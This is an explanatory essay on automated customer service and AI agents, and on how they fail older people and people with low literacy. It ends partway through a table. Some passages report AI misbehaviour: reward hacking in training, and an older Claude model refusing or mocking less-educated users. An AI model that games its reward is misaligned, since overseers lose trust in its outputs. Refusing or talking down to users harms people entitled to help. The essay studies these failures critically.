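A manager who compares the totals for staff and machine sees that the machine resolves 20 more cases, and replaces the staff. The machine resolves 120 more cases among the 800 people but 100 fewer among the 200, who now account for 140 of the 180 failures. If all 180 hang up before the machine transfers them, the containment rate, which is the share of calls never transferred to staff, is 100%.

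The total hides the loss only because the people who struggle make up less than about 23% of the public. Above that share, the same success rates would make the total fall, and the manager would probably notice. The mixed arrangement in the last column does better than either staff or machine alone, but a manager who compares only those two never considers it.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

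*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses mathematically what an incomplete objective can do. In its model, an agent acts on behalf of one principal, a person or organisation that cares about L features of the world, called attributes. A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and U(s) is how much the principal values that state. U rises whenever any attribute rises.

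Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i can't fall below a floor, bᵢ. The principal can't write down everything it cares about, so it gives the agent a proxy objective, Ũ, which depends on only J of the L attributes. The agent then keeps changing the world to raise Ũ.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute k ends up at its floor, so that sₖ = bₖ. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The agent could lower it without affecting Ũ and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that Ũ includes. This would increase the agent's score, so the process could not have settled. The agent lowers the omitted attribute only because doing so frees resources it can use.

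They acknowledge that ending up at the floor isn't necessarily bad, because the floor may be high or the attribute may matter little. They add two conditions that together guarantee harm. First, for every value of u, the feasible states worth at least u to the principal must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. When both conditions hold, pursuing the proxy eventually lowers the principal's utility to u or below.

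An example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why the lower limit on a neglected good matters. True value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

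Neth also objects that compactness rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, and proposes a simpler condition. Suppose an omitted attribute is above its lowest point today, and every possible state in which it is at its lowest point is worse than today's. Then fully optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. This condition is easier to apply to a public service, because one can ask directly whether any saving would make up for leaving a particular group with no service.

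### Reading the attributes as different people

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, so treating the attributes in their model as different people's needs extends the model. Neth allows this reading but points out that it assumes someone has solved the problem of comparing one person's well-being with another's. Counting cases avoids the problem by treating a lost parcel and a lost pension as equal.

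The extension is weakest when the organization setting the objective doesn't care about the people it leaves out. In the model, the principal cares about the omitted attributes and so loses by omitting them. But a fast-food chain whose kiosks drive away a few older customers may have got exactly what it wanted, in which case there is no loss in the model's terms. The model fits a pension agency better, because the agency exists to pay everyone who is entitled to a pension.

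Needs also compete less in real life than in the model, where raising any attribute uses up resources. A clearer letter helps good readers as well as poor ones, and may save the agency money on phone calls. Agencies also don't optimise relentlessly until they reach a final state. In the invented example, the machine still serves 60 of the 200.

The total in that example counts each of the 200 as much as anyone else, but it omits how the successes are divided. The theorem applies more directly if the agency judges itself by a measure that reflects only the 800, such as the satisfaction of people who complete the process. A phone line for the 200 then improves nothing that the agency measures, so the agency will always see a better use for the money.

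People's needs can be left out of an objective in three ways. An organisation may never measure them, it may stop detecting them when people leave and stop producing data, or it may know about them but prioritise something else.

### Needs that nobody measures

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective. In the simulation, overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system increasingly sacrifices diversity and well-being. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that such an objective will keep working.

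Much of what the clerk did for the widow at the pension office is similarly hard to count. An agency can easily record whether she filed a claim and how long it took, but the agency would have to ask her to find out whether she understood that she could delay part of the claim.

Developers of AI models have a version of the same problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they can't train a model directly on what they want, so they use a proxy reward built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Early in training, a high reward goes with good answers, but later the model can learn to earn it with answers that only look good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If all the raters read well, they could give top marks to an answer that is too difficult for someone with low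 literacy.

Companies also use proxies to measure a system's success once it is in service. Intercom sells businesses an AI customer-service agent called Fin. In reply to a post by bosbeest, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, the company explained that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. A conversation would therefore count as resolved if the customer couldn't follow the answer and gave up. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later reopens the same conversation, according to another post on its forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). But the post's writer could find nobody discussing customers who come back another way, such as by telephone.

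### When people leave, their data go too

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service whose developers repeatedly retrain it on data from its current users. Each time, they choose the version with the lowest average error. If a group of users gets poor results, its members are more likely to leave, so the group shrinks and counts for less in the average. The next version may then serve the group even worse, causing more of its members to leave.

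In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similarly high accuracy. Small random differences were enough to start one group's decline, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from that group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) describes the same self-reinforcing loop.

The success rate can mislead even if nobody retrains the agency's machine. Suppose that everyone whose case the machine fails to resolve stops using it, and nobody new arrives. In the next round, 760 of the 800 and 60 of the 200 come back. The machine resolves 722 and 18 of their cases, so its success rate rises from 82% to 90%. In the round after that, the rate reaches 93%, although the machine is no better than before and only 18 of the original 200 still use it. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about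 Hashimoto and colleagues' model, in which overall accuracy can improve because the badly served group contributes less and less to it.

Public services probably lose people more slowly than this, because a pensioner has no rival agency to go to and may keep trying. But those who stop trying are also missing from the tests that organisations use to improve their services.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily users. Doubling the length of a test typically only halves the bias toward heavy users.

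Someone who visits with probability p each day has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of appearing in a k-day test. A person who contacts the pension agency about once a year has about a 4% chance of appearing in a two-week test. For someone who has given up, p is zero, so she won't appear however long the test runs. Wang and colleagues offer a statistical correction for infrequent users, but it assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, and a bad phone line would affect that.

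A test can still detect people who leave while it is running. If the agency sent half its callers to the machine at random and counted every hang-up as a failure, it could see how badly the machine served the 200, but only by looking at their results separately, because the average would still favour the machine. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) explains how LinkedIn searches its A/B tests for such differences between groups. To do the same for literacy, an agency would need some way of knowing how well its callers read.

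### Why complaints don't fill the gap

Complaints could reveal what the tests miss, but most dissatisfied people don't complain. In research for Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025), almost 24% of people had experienced poor care in the National Health Service (NHS) in the past year, according to a summary by Healthwatch Northumberland. Of those, 56% did nothing about it, and fewer than one in ten made a formal complaint.

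Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues' *Complaints Research* (2023), a survey for the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, found that older people were more likely than young adults to complain when they were unhappy with a service. Of the UK adults who had been unhappy with one, 73% of those aged 18 to 29 hadn't complained, compared with 56% of people in their sixties and 64% of people aged 70 and over. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS in England, had earlier called older people "the silent majority" in *Frail older people too afraid to complain about poor care*. The survey was online, so it left out older people who never use the internet, and they may well complain less.

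Poorer people have a stronger reason to keep quiet. Among people who were unhappy but didn't complain, 38% of those with household incomes below £20,000 worried that complaining would affect the service they received later, compared with 19% of those with incomes of £60,000 or more. MDDUS's *Older patients use NHS more but complain less* reports that people earning under £14,000 were also less likely to complain about the NHS during the pandemic than those earning between £41,000 and £55,000 (31% compared with 39%). People with low literacy have the same difficulty with a written complaint as with the form they want to complain about.

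Less schooling and older age were also linked to opposite patterns of complaints to New York's 311 service, which residents use to report problems such as broken heating. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) found that neighbourhoods that complained more than expected had higher incomes, more educated residents and more elderly people. The study compared neighbourhoods, so it doesn't prove that the elderly residents were the ones complaining.

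Officials who handle reports fairly, in order of risk, can still reach some neighbourhoods late if residents there take longer to report problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) found that, for the highest-risk incidents handled by New York's parks department, much of the delay in fixing a problem came before anyone reported it.

### Needs that are known but outweighed

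An organisation can measure everybody's needs and still sacrifice some of them. In Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues' *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an agent's objective includes every attribute people care about, but the agent trades them off at the wrong rate. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. At some trade-off rates, it serves as many meals as the budget allows and gives up satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove when such harmful rates exist, but don't establish how likely training is to produce one.

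Adding up resolved cases also gives every case equal weight. The machine resolves 120 more cases than the staff among the 800 and 100 fewer among the 200, so it scores higher. If each success among the 200 counted more than 1.2 times as much as one among the 800, the staff would score higher. A higher weight might be reasonable if the 200 have fewer other ways to solve their problems. Someone who simply adds up the cases may not realise that they have chosen a weight.

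### Is this just budgeting?

A manager could reply that every budget leaves some needs unmet, and that an agency that resolves more cases with fewer staff is doing what taxpayers want. The 120 people who gained matter as much as the 100 who lost. Measuring everyone's needs also costs money. Neth compares the cost of finding and pursuing the true objective with the "proxy loss", the difference in value between the best possible outcome and the one the proxy leads to. When the cost is greater than the loss, the proxy is the better choice.

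This answer is good when managers know what they are giving up. If they disclose that the machine will fail 140 of the 200 and decide to spend the savings on hospitals, they have made a political choice that others can challenge. The answer is much weaker when nobody measured the need or the people have already left, because even a rough version of Neth's comparison requires an estimate of the loss.

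In the example, a manager who looks only at 800 and 820 never estimates the cost of each extra success, though it would be easy to do. Keeping staff for the 200 would resolve 100 more cases than the machine alone, or one extra success for every two staffed conversations. The US Postal Service paid $5.91 for an employee's time on a tracking call, so at that rate each extra success would cost about $12. A pension claim takes much longer than a parcel query, but it can also be worth thousands of dollars.

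The agency's budget also leaves out unpaid work by people outside the agency. Suppose relatives help the 140 people whom the machine fails, and get 100 of them through. The agency's total rises to 920, the same as it would have been with staff for the 200. The relatives may be happy to help, and some will do it better than a clerk. But part of what the agency records as a saving is their time, and the other 40 people still go without.

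Charities also do some of this work, including telling the agency that something is wrong. In Gosschalk and colleagues' focus groups, most people said they would turn to friends and family when they had trouble with a public service. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Breaking down the barriers* reports that older patients may not complain unless a relative, friend or advocacy group gets involved. An older person with none of these is therefore more likely to go without help, and the agency is less likely to hear about it.

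### Holding some things fixed and revising the rest

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to stop the agent from affecting anything its objective leaves out, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the example, the agency would let the machine take over only where the 200 would be served at least as well as before, which leads to the mixed arrangement and its 920 successes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

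Another remedy is for the principal to check the state of the world regularly and either give the agent a new objective or switch it off. The new objective should cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the value gained per extra unit of resources. Regular review guarantees improvement only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the reviews to keep up. If the agent might waste resources, switching it off immediately is the safest course in the worst case.

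Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each review, the objective covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent holds everything else fixed. The agent then moves resources from where they do least good to where they do most. Under assumptions that include diminishing returns, this process approaches the best possible outcome.

Neth replies that this requires the principal to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and a principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, looking for a better proxy and starting again. That depends on somebody noticing, which is difficult if the harm is delayed or the people affected no longer speak up.

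Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to give extra weight to the cases with the largest errors, rather than minimise the average error. This limits how poorly the system can perform for any group above a chosen minimum size, and developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. In a trial with a text-autocomplete system, it raised satisfaction among minority users. Judging the invented agency by its worst-served group would favour the staff, who resolve 80% of the 200's cases, over the machine, which resolves 30%. But the method works only while the group is still supplying data, and no algorithm can protect a group whose share of the data has fallen close to zero.

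Indiana reviewed its welfare system and switched it off. One reason it gave was that IBM had missed its target for abandoned calls. If the contract had instead rewarded containment, the share of calls that end without reaching a member of staff, those abandoned calls would have counted in IBM's favour.

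## Does conversational AI serve the people whom earlier machines shut out?

Phone menus, kiosks and web forms make people choose from prewritten options. Conversational AI, software that can discuss almost anything in ordinary language, could let them describe their problem instead. A widow could explain late at night, in the language she speaks best, that her husband has died. The system could ask when he stopped work, tell her she may be able to claim one benefit now and another later, and fill in the form from her answers. She could photograph a letter, listen to the system read it out, and ask what a sentence meant as many times as she liked, with nobody waiting behind her. If the system remembered the conversation, she could carry on the following week without starting again.

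People who can't read have the most to gain from conversational AI. HelpAge India's *Climate Resilient Ageing* (2026) surveyed 2,224 older people in rural India and reported that 59% had no formal education. Of those, 97% could neither read nor write. A simpler form would do little for them, but a service they could use by speaking might help.

There was evidence for this long before today's AI. In 2011 Medhi and colleagues compared how people with low literacy in India used text, picture and voice interfaces for sending money by mobile phone. Participants strongly preferred the versions without text. They completed more tasks with pictures, but were faster and needed less help when they could speak to the system.

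### Trials with older people

The largest recent trial is a pilot in 110 villages in Bihar, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal. According to HelpAge International's *An inclusive digital future for older people* (2026), 4,137 older people completed a programme meant to help them understand AI and use it safely. The charity ran it with two of its member organisations and the consulting firm EY. Eight "Digital Champions" and 40 village volunteers supported the participants, about one for every 86.

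The pilot is good evidence that thousands of older villagers will finish a course on AI when local people help them. But the number who finished doesn't show how many could use AI alone afterwards, or whether anyone got a pension or saw a doctor as a result.

*Bridging accessibility gaps in self-service environments with mobile conversational AI* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean team's test of Chaltteok, an AI agent that runs on the customer's own phone and is meant to let her order without using the kiosk. She tells it what she wants by voice, text or braille, and it finds the items on the menu and handles the payment. Thirteen people tried six tasks in a simulated café, and all of them completed every task without help. They gave the agent an average usability score of 84.8 out of 100.

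Only four of the 13 participants were older adults, and the other nine were blind or had low vision. The older participants found the agent slightly easier to use than the others did, but it reduced their difficulties less, probably because they could already manage a kiosk fairly well. Ordering took about four minutes on average, longer than most of Nam and colleagues' older respondents said they needed at an ordinary kiosk. An agent on the phone could still spare customers the pressure of a queue, if they can order sitting down. The study couldn't test this because the café was simulated.

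In a larger American study, *Older adults' experience with virtual conversational agents for health data collection*, Wilczewski, Soni and colleagues (2023) asked 260 people aged 60 and over to complete a medical form by answering a chatbot's questions about their health and circumstances. They randomly assigned participants to a form with 21, 30 or 66 questions. On seven-point scales, participants rated the chatbot 5.8 for ease of use and 4.7 for usefulness, and they reported very little mental effort. Those given the longest form found the chatbot less useful than those given the shortest. Equal numbers of participants were keen and unenthusiastic about recommending it.

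The study took place in 2022, and the chatbot was a scripted form rather than a modern conversational system. Some participants wanted to be able to ask it questions. All the participants came from an online panel, so they already used the internet. About 65% had a degree and only five were over 80. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with a paper form or a receptionist, and they measured what participants thought of it, not whether participants filled in the form correctly.

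*Human interaction with a virtual assistant in preparation for in-hospital orthopedic consultation* describes older patients with hip or knee arthritis who talked to an assistant before seeing a specialist. They found it easy to use and would consider using one again. This study also did not test accuracy, and the researchers left checking an AI-written summary for the doctor to future work.

These trials make it hard to argue that older people are unwilling or unable to talk to machines. The trials provide much less evidence about low literacy, because neither the Korean nor the American study compared good and poor readers. In every trial, someone also recruited the participants and introduced them to the system.

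### Who uses AI without an invitation?

The share of Americans aged 50 and over using generative AI rose from 9% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, according to AARP research cited in The News International's *Why more retirees are turning to AI chatbots than ever* (2026). Some users paste insurance summaries or enrolment forms for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, into a chatbot and ask what they mean, as they might once have asked a clerk or a relative. But 70% of the age group wasn't using generative AI, and the group includes many people who still work. The same article cites a Pew Research Center finding that only 6% of people aged 65 and over felt very confident using a chatbot, compared with about 30% of adults under 30.

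EY's *How older generations are engaging with AI*, an international survey of people aged 60 to 85, found that two in five had never used AI or had tried it only once or twice, while about one in five used it often. People who still had a job used it at roughly three times the rate of retirees. Women were more likely than men to have never used it (31% compared with 20%). Those who had tried it were mostly satisfied, but people who expected to dislike it presumably hadn't tried it.

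EY conducted the research with Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. Both companies sell AI, but the results were still unfavourable to it. More than a third of respondents said they didn't know where to start, and two in five worried about their personal data. Some respondents may have used AI without realising it, since banks and search engines now build it into their services.

The gap between workers and retired people suggests that many people learn to use AI at work. If so, people who retired before about 2023 missed that chance, much as an earlier generation did with the internet.

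### Do some people get worse answers?

Getting people to use a chatbot helps them only if it answers them as well as it answers everyone else. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this on three large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. They gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about science and 817 designed to expose common misconceptions. They put a short description of the person asking before each question, varying the person's education, fluency in English and country. They then compared the answers with those the model gave without a description.

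In one experiment, each pair of descriptions used similar language and listed the same hobbies, so that only education differed. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No description | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
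| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment, but in another with different descriptions, it scored two or three percentage points lower for less educated people. Llama, a much smaller model, did badly whenever it was given any description, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. Its results look more like distraction than bias against people with little schooling.

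Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. The figure for less educated Americans was 3.0%, so less schooling alone did not raise the refusal rate. In one refusal, the model declined to say when ovulation occurs, and in another it told the user that the question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined the refusals by hand and judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking.

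The descriptions were close to caricature. Alexei, one of the less educated users, introduces himself in broken English as a villager who likes fishing and mending old cars. The researchers accept that this may have exaggerated the results and that people don't usually describe themselves before asking a question. They argue that the results still matter because chatbots increasingly remember what users have told them. An agency that gave its AI agent a claimant's file would also be giving it a description of that person.

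In February 2026, the MIT News article *AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* presented the findings as being about "leading AI models". Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version that March. But all three models came out in 2023 or 2024, and much more capable ones had replaced them by then.

### What changed in newer models

A comparison of three Claude models from 2024 suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) described the person asking as a reader at a basic, intermediate or advanced level. On biomedical questions, the oldest model, Claude 3 Sonnet, was right 31% of the time for basic readers and 41% for advanced ones, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 51% and 52% of the time. But on a set of very hard science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% for basic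 readers and 54% for advanced ones. At least one of the basic readers was a young student, so the results may not carry over to adults with low literacy.

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of low literacy on a more recent model. A model rewrote medical exam questions in simple, slightly vague everyday language without removing any clinical facts. GPT-5.4-mini answered 82.4% of the rewritten questions correctly, compared with 83.4% when the original questions came with expert instructions on how to reason.

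That difference is statistically significant but amounts to one question in 100, and part of it may come from the added instructions rather than the plainer language. No other pair of versions differed significantly. These results are reassuring about wording but less so about real conversations, because the rewritten questions still contained everything the model needed. A patient who has trouble explaining herself may forget to say when the pain began, and a model can't give her a good answer unless it asks.

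Larger effects appear when people want help with writing. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical mistakes into their replies. But when a request was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the reply tended to be weaker in the same respect.

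Another model rated the overall quality of the replies on a five-point scale. Each one-point increase in an aspect of the user's fluency, measured on a four-point scale, was associated with a quality rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the relationship is linear, a user at the top of the scale in one aspect would get replies rated 0.12 to 0.42 points higher than a user at the bottom. By comparison, replies from a model ten times as large were rated about 0.21 points higher. Someone who asks for help with a letter to her landlord because she writes badly may therefore get a somewhat worse letter than a fluent writer would.

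These figures are uncertain because the model's ratings agreed only moderately with human judges' ratings, and the less fluent translations may have lost some of the original meaning. The requests also imitate people writing in a second language, who may read very well in their first.

Models may respond more to what people say about themselves than to how they sound. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models requests in which the user either stated his race or nationality or wrote in a dialect associated with it. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black but almost never when the instruction was in African American English, although their replies to the dialect were also more negative on sensitive subjects. The study did not cover education. If the same holds for schooling, a caller who merely sounds uneducated would face less of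 a penalty than Poole-Dayan and colleagues' descriptions suggest, and one whose file records that she left school at 14 might face more.

Outright refusals now seem rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never did, while the older GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu. The questions didn't describe the person asking, so the results don't show whether a model would still refuse to answer Alexei.

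An accurate answer can also be too hard to read. *DischargeBench* (2026) had models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients and estimated the American school grade needed to follow each explanation. The estimate is based on word and sentence length, so it doesn't measure whether a patient understood. The target was grade 6 to 8. GPT-5.5 came close, at 8.5, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote at 10.6. MedGemma, an open-weight medical model, met the target, and its largest version scored almost as well as the GPT-5 models on clarity and clinical relevance. A good explanation can therefore use simple language, and an operator could ask a model for simpler wording.

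The newer results suggest that the worst failures of 2024 have become less common, and that the remaining gap is small when a question contains all the necessary facts. But none of the newer tests used questions that people with low literacy had written or spoken themselves, and none compared older people with younger ones. Results also depend heavily on the model, and several of the worse ones came from small, cheap models that an agency trying to save money might well choose.

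### Companies that brought people back

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human, but it kept the assistant.

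In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank had said the bot was reducing the number of calls its staff received. The staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer the phones. The bank then admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant.

Both cases predate the current generation of AI, and two companies are too few to establish how common such reversals are. The cases also don't show how older customers or those with low literacy fared. They do show that a company can misjudge a replacement even when dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, an option that people claiming a state pension don't have.

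### Which of the clerk's jobs can AI do?

Some of what the clerk did for the widow at the pension office requires only knowledge of the rules and a patient conversation. An AI agent can match what she says to the office's categories, explain why she might delay part of her claim, and question a number that looks wrong.

Jin and colleagues tested a version of this translating work by having one model rewrite each request clearly before another answered it. With this step added, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting could drop an important detail or misread an ambiguous request. A clerk can make the same mistakes, but the widow is more likely to be there to correct her.

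It is harder for an agent to notice that the widow hasn't understood. It could ask her to explain her choice in her own words, which a busy clerk may not have time to do, but she may agree with everything it says. Her hesitations might show that she is confused, but speech recognition software often leaves them out of the transcript.

Other jobs depend on the access and permissions that the operator gives the agent. Chaltteok could buy a coffee because it had access to the simulated café's menu and payment system. A general chatbot could have told a claimant in Indiana that "failure to cooperate" probably meant a missing document, but only an agent with access to her file could have told her that the document was her payslip. To accept a new copy and stop the refusal, the agent would also have needed permission to change the file.

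An agent needs still more authority to accept a late claim because the widow was nursing her husband. An operator has reason to be cautious about granting that authority, since people who discovered which explanation worked could use it thousands of times before anyone noticed. If the agent can't make exceptions, it needs to be able to transfer her to someone who can, but an operator that judges the agent by its containment rate has a reason to make transfers difficult.

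AI should be better than a clerk at noticing when many people have trouble with the same letter, because it can search every conversation instead of relying on one person's memory. The operator still has to ask for this information and rewrite the letter. The conversations also leave out anyone too confused by the letter to get in touch.

The widow went to the office to report a death and learned that she had a choice she hadn't known about. An AI agent could tell her the same thing, but only once they were talking. Improving the agent's answers won't help her if she avoids computers and doesn't know there is anything to ask.

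The agency knows that her husband has died, so it could have the agent telephone her. But an unexpected call from a machine about her pension would sound much like a fraud, and she would be sensible to hang up. She might listen to someone she knew, and in the Indian villages the volunteers filled that role.

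## How do other people's AI agents affect those who have none?

A widow who hangs up on the pension agency's AI agent may still lose out to agents that work for other people. One of them may get the appointment or flat she wanted, and if everyone she spoke to was human, she would have no reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number. The first of its three dimensions is availability, which means that a suitable agent is offered where a person lives and that she can use it, given its price, its language and her own skills. A man with low literacy, for example, may be offered an agent but be unable to use it because it takes only typed instructions. Some people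 also choose not to have an agent.

An agent's quality includes how well it reasons, how fast and reliable it is, how it tends to behave, and which other systems it can reach. The number of agents a person has matters because someone with twenty can contact twenty clinics at once, although the gains shrink if the agents are all alike.

Sharp and colleagues argue that the gap between people with and without AI agents differs from earlier digital divides because people can hand over whole tasks to agents, many at a time, and because agents compete directly with one another. Someone with a computer could already beat someone without one to a concert ticket, but they had to sit at the computer to buy it.

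### A hundred appointments

Suppose a clinic has 100 appointments next week and 300 patients who want one. It releases the appointments on its website at midnight and opens its phone lines at nine. Some patients have told their AI agents to check the site every minute and book the first free slot. The rest call when the phone lines open. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody books online by hand.

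If 60 patients have agents, the agents take 60 appointments within a minute or so of midnight. At nine, 240 people ring for the remaining 40, so each has a one-in-six chance. If everyone had telephoned, each person's chance would have been one in three.

| Patients with agents | Chance of an appointment with an agent | Appointments left at nine | Callers | Chance for each caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
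| 0 | – | 100 | 300 | 33% |
| 30 | 100% | 70 | 270 | 26% |
| 60 | 100% | 40 | 240 | 17% |
| 90 | 100% | 10 | 210 | 5% |
| 150 | 67% | 0 | 150 | 0% |
| 300 | 33% | 0 | 0 | – |

The callers never deal with any AI. They speak to a receptionist, who truthfully tells most of them that no appointments are left. The clinic's figures look healthy because in every row it fills all 100 appointments and 200 patients go without; only the mix of patients who miss out differs between rows. The early losses are also hard to notice, since a fall from 33% to 26% in a caller's chance of getting an appointment feels like ordinary bad luck.

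Once all 300 patients have agents, their chances are back to one in three. They benefit from no longer having to ring at nine, but by then a patient without an agent has no chance.

Booking a doctor's appointment by phone was already unfair, because it favoured people who were free at nine and could keep redialling. A patient too ill to do that might gain a lot from an agent. But neither method gives priority to the patients who most need a doctor. Whether an agent owes anything to the patients who lose out to it is a separate question.

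Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) make the same prediction in passing in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. If AIs become far more efficient at obtaining scarce things such as concert tickets or apartment leases, they write, "non-users may be at a distinct disadvantage". They add that agents willing to take more risks than most people do could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risks too, just as careful drivers have to speed up when the traffic around them breaks the limit. For instance, a tenant might have to make an offer on a flat she hasn't seen. The paper gives no data on either point.

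### What ordinary bots have already done

Nobody seems to have measured whether personal AI agents take public appointments from people who telephone, but simpler software has been taking them for years. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes cases from several countries in which touts used programs to book free appointments as soon as they appeared. The touts held the slots under false names, then cancelled and instantly rebooked them for paying customers. People paid up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Touts sold tickets to see doctors at prestigious Chinese hospitals for up to 50 times the official price.

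A practical driving test in Britain officially costs £62 on a weekday, but learners reportedly pay third parties up to £500 to book one, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). The average wait was 22 weeks in September 2025, up from just over five in early 2020. The National Audit Office's *Watchdog urges DVSA to address driving test delay backlog* says that third parties now book many of the slots, often with bots, and that the testing agency has too few examiners. The bots affect who waits longest in a queue caused by this shortage.

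A personal agent doesn't resell what it books, so its user would pay a subscription instead of £500. More people could afford this much lower price. But the evidence still applies directly to personal agents in one respect, because software is faster than people whenever booking is first come, first served. IPP (2021), a French policy institute, observes that such systems seem egalitarian if people can get online and find their way around easily.

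Hakimov and colleagues propose a lottery. The office collects requests over a period such as a day, draws lots, and puts any cancelled appointment into the next draw. Speed no longer helps, and touts can't transfer a slot to a customer. In the researchers' laboratory experiments, touts made no profit under the lottery and the people seeking appointments did better. A lottery would remove the advantage of agents that check every minute. Each of the 300 patients in the example would have a one-in-three chance, as long as the clinic took requests by telephone too and checked identities so that nobody entered twice. The clinic would also learn how many people wanted an appointment, which it can't tell when booking is first come, first served. It would still need a separate way to see urgent cases.

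### What a better agent is worth

Even if everybody had an agent, some people would have better ones. *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test of this by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about which belongings they would sell and what they might buy. Each employee then got a Claude agent and a $100 budget. For a week the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without checking back with anyone. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

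At the same time, Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which the deals didn't count. In the real market and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the remaining two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know that the models differed.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
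|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
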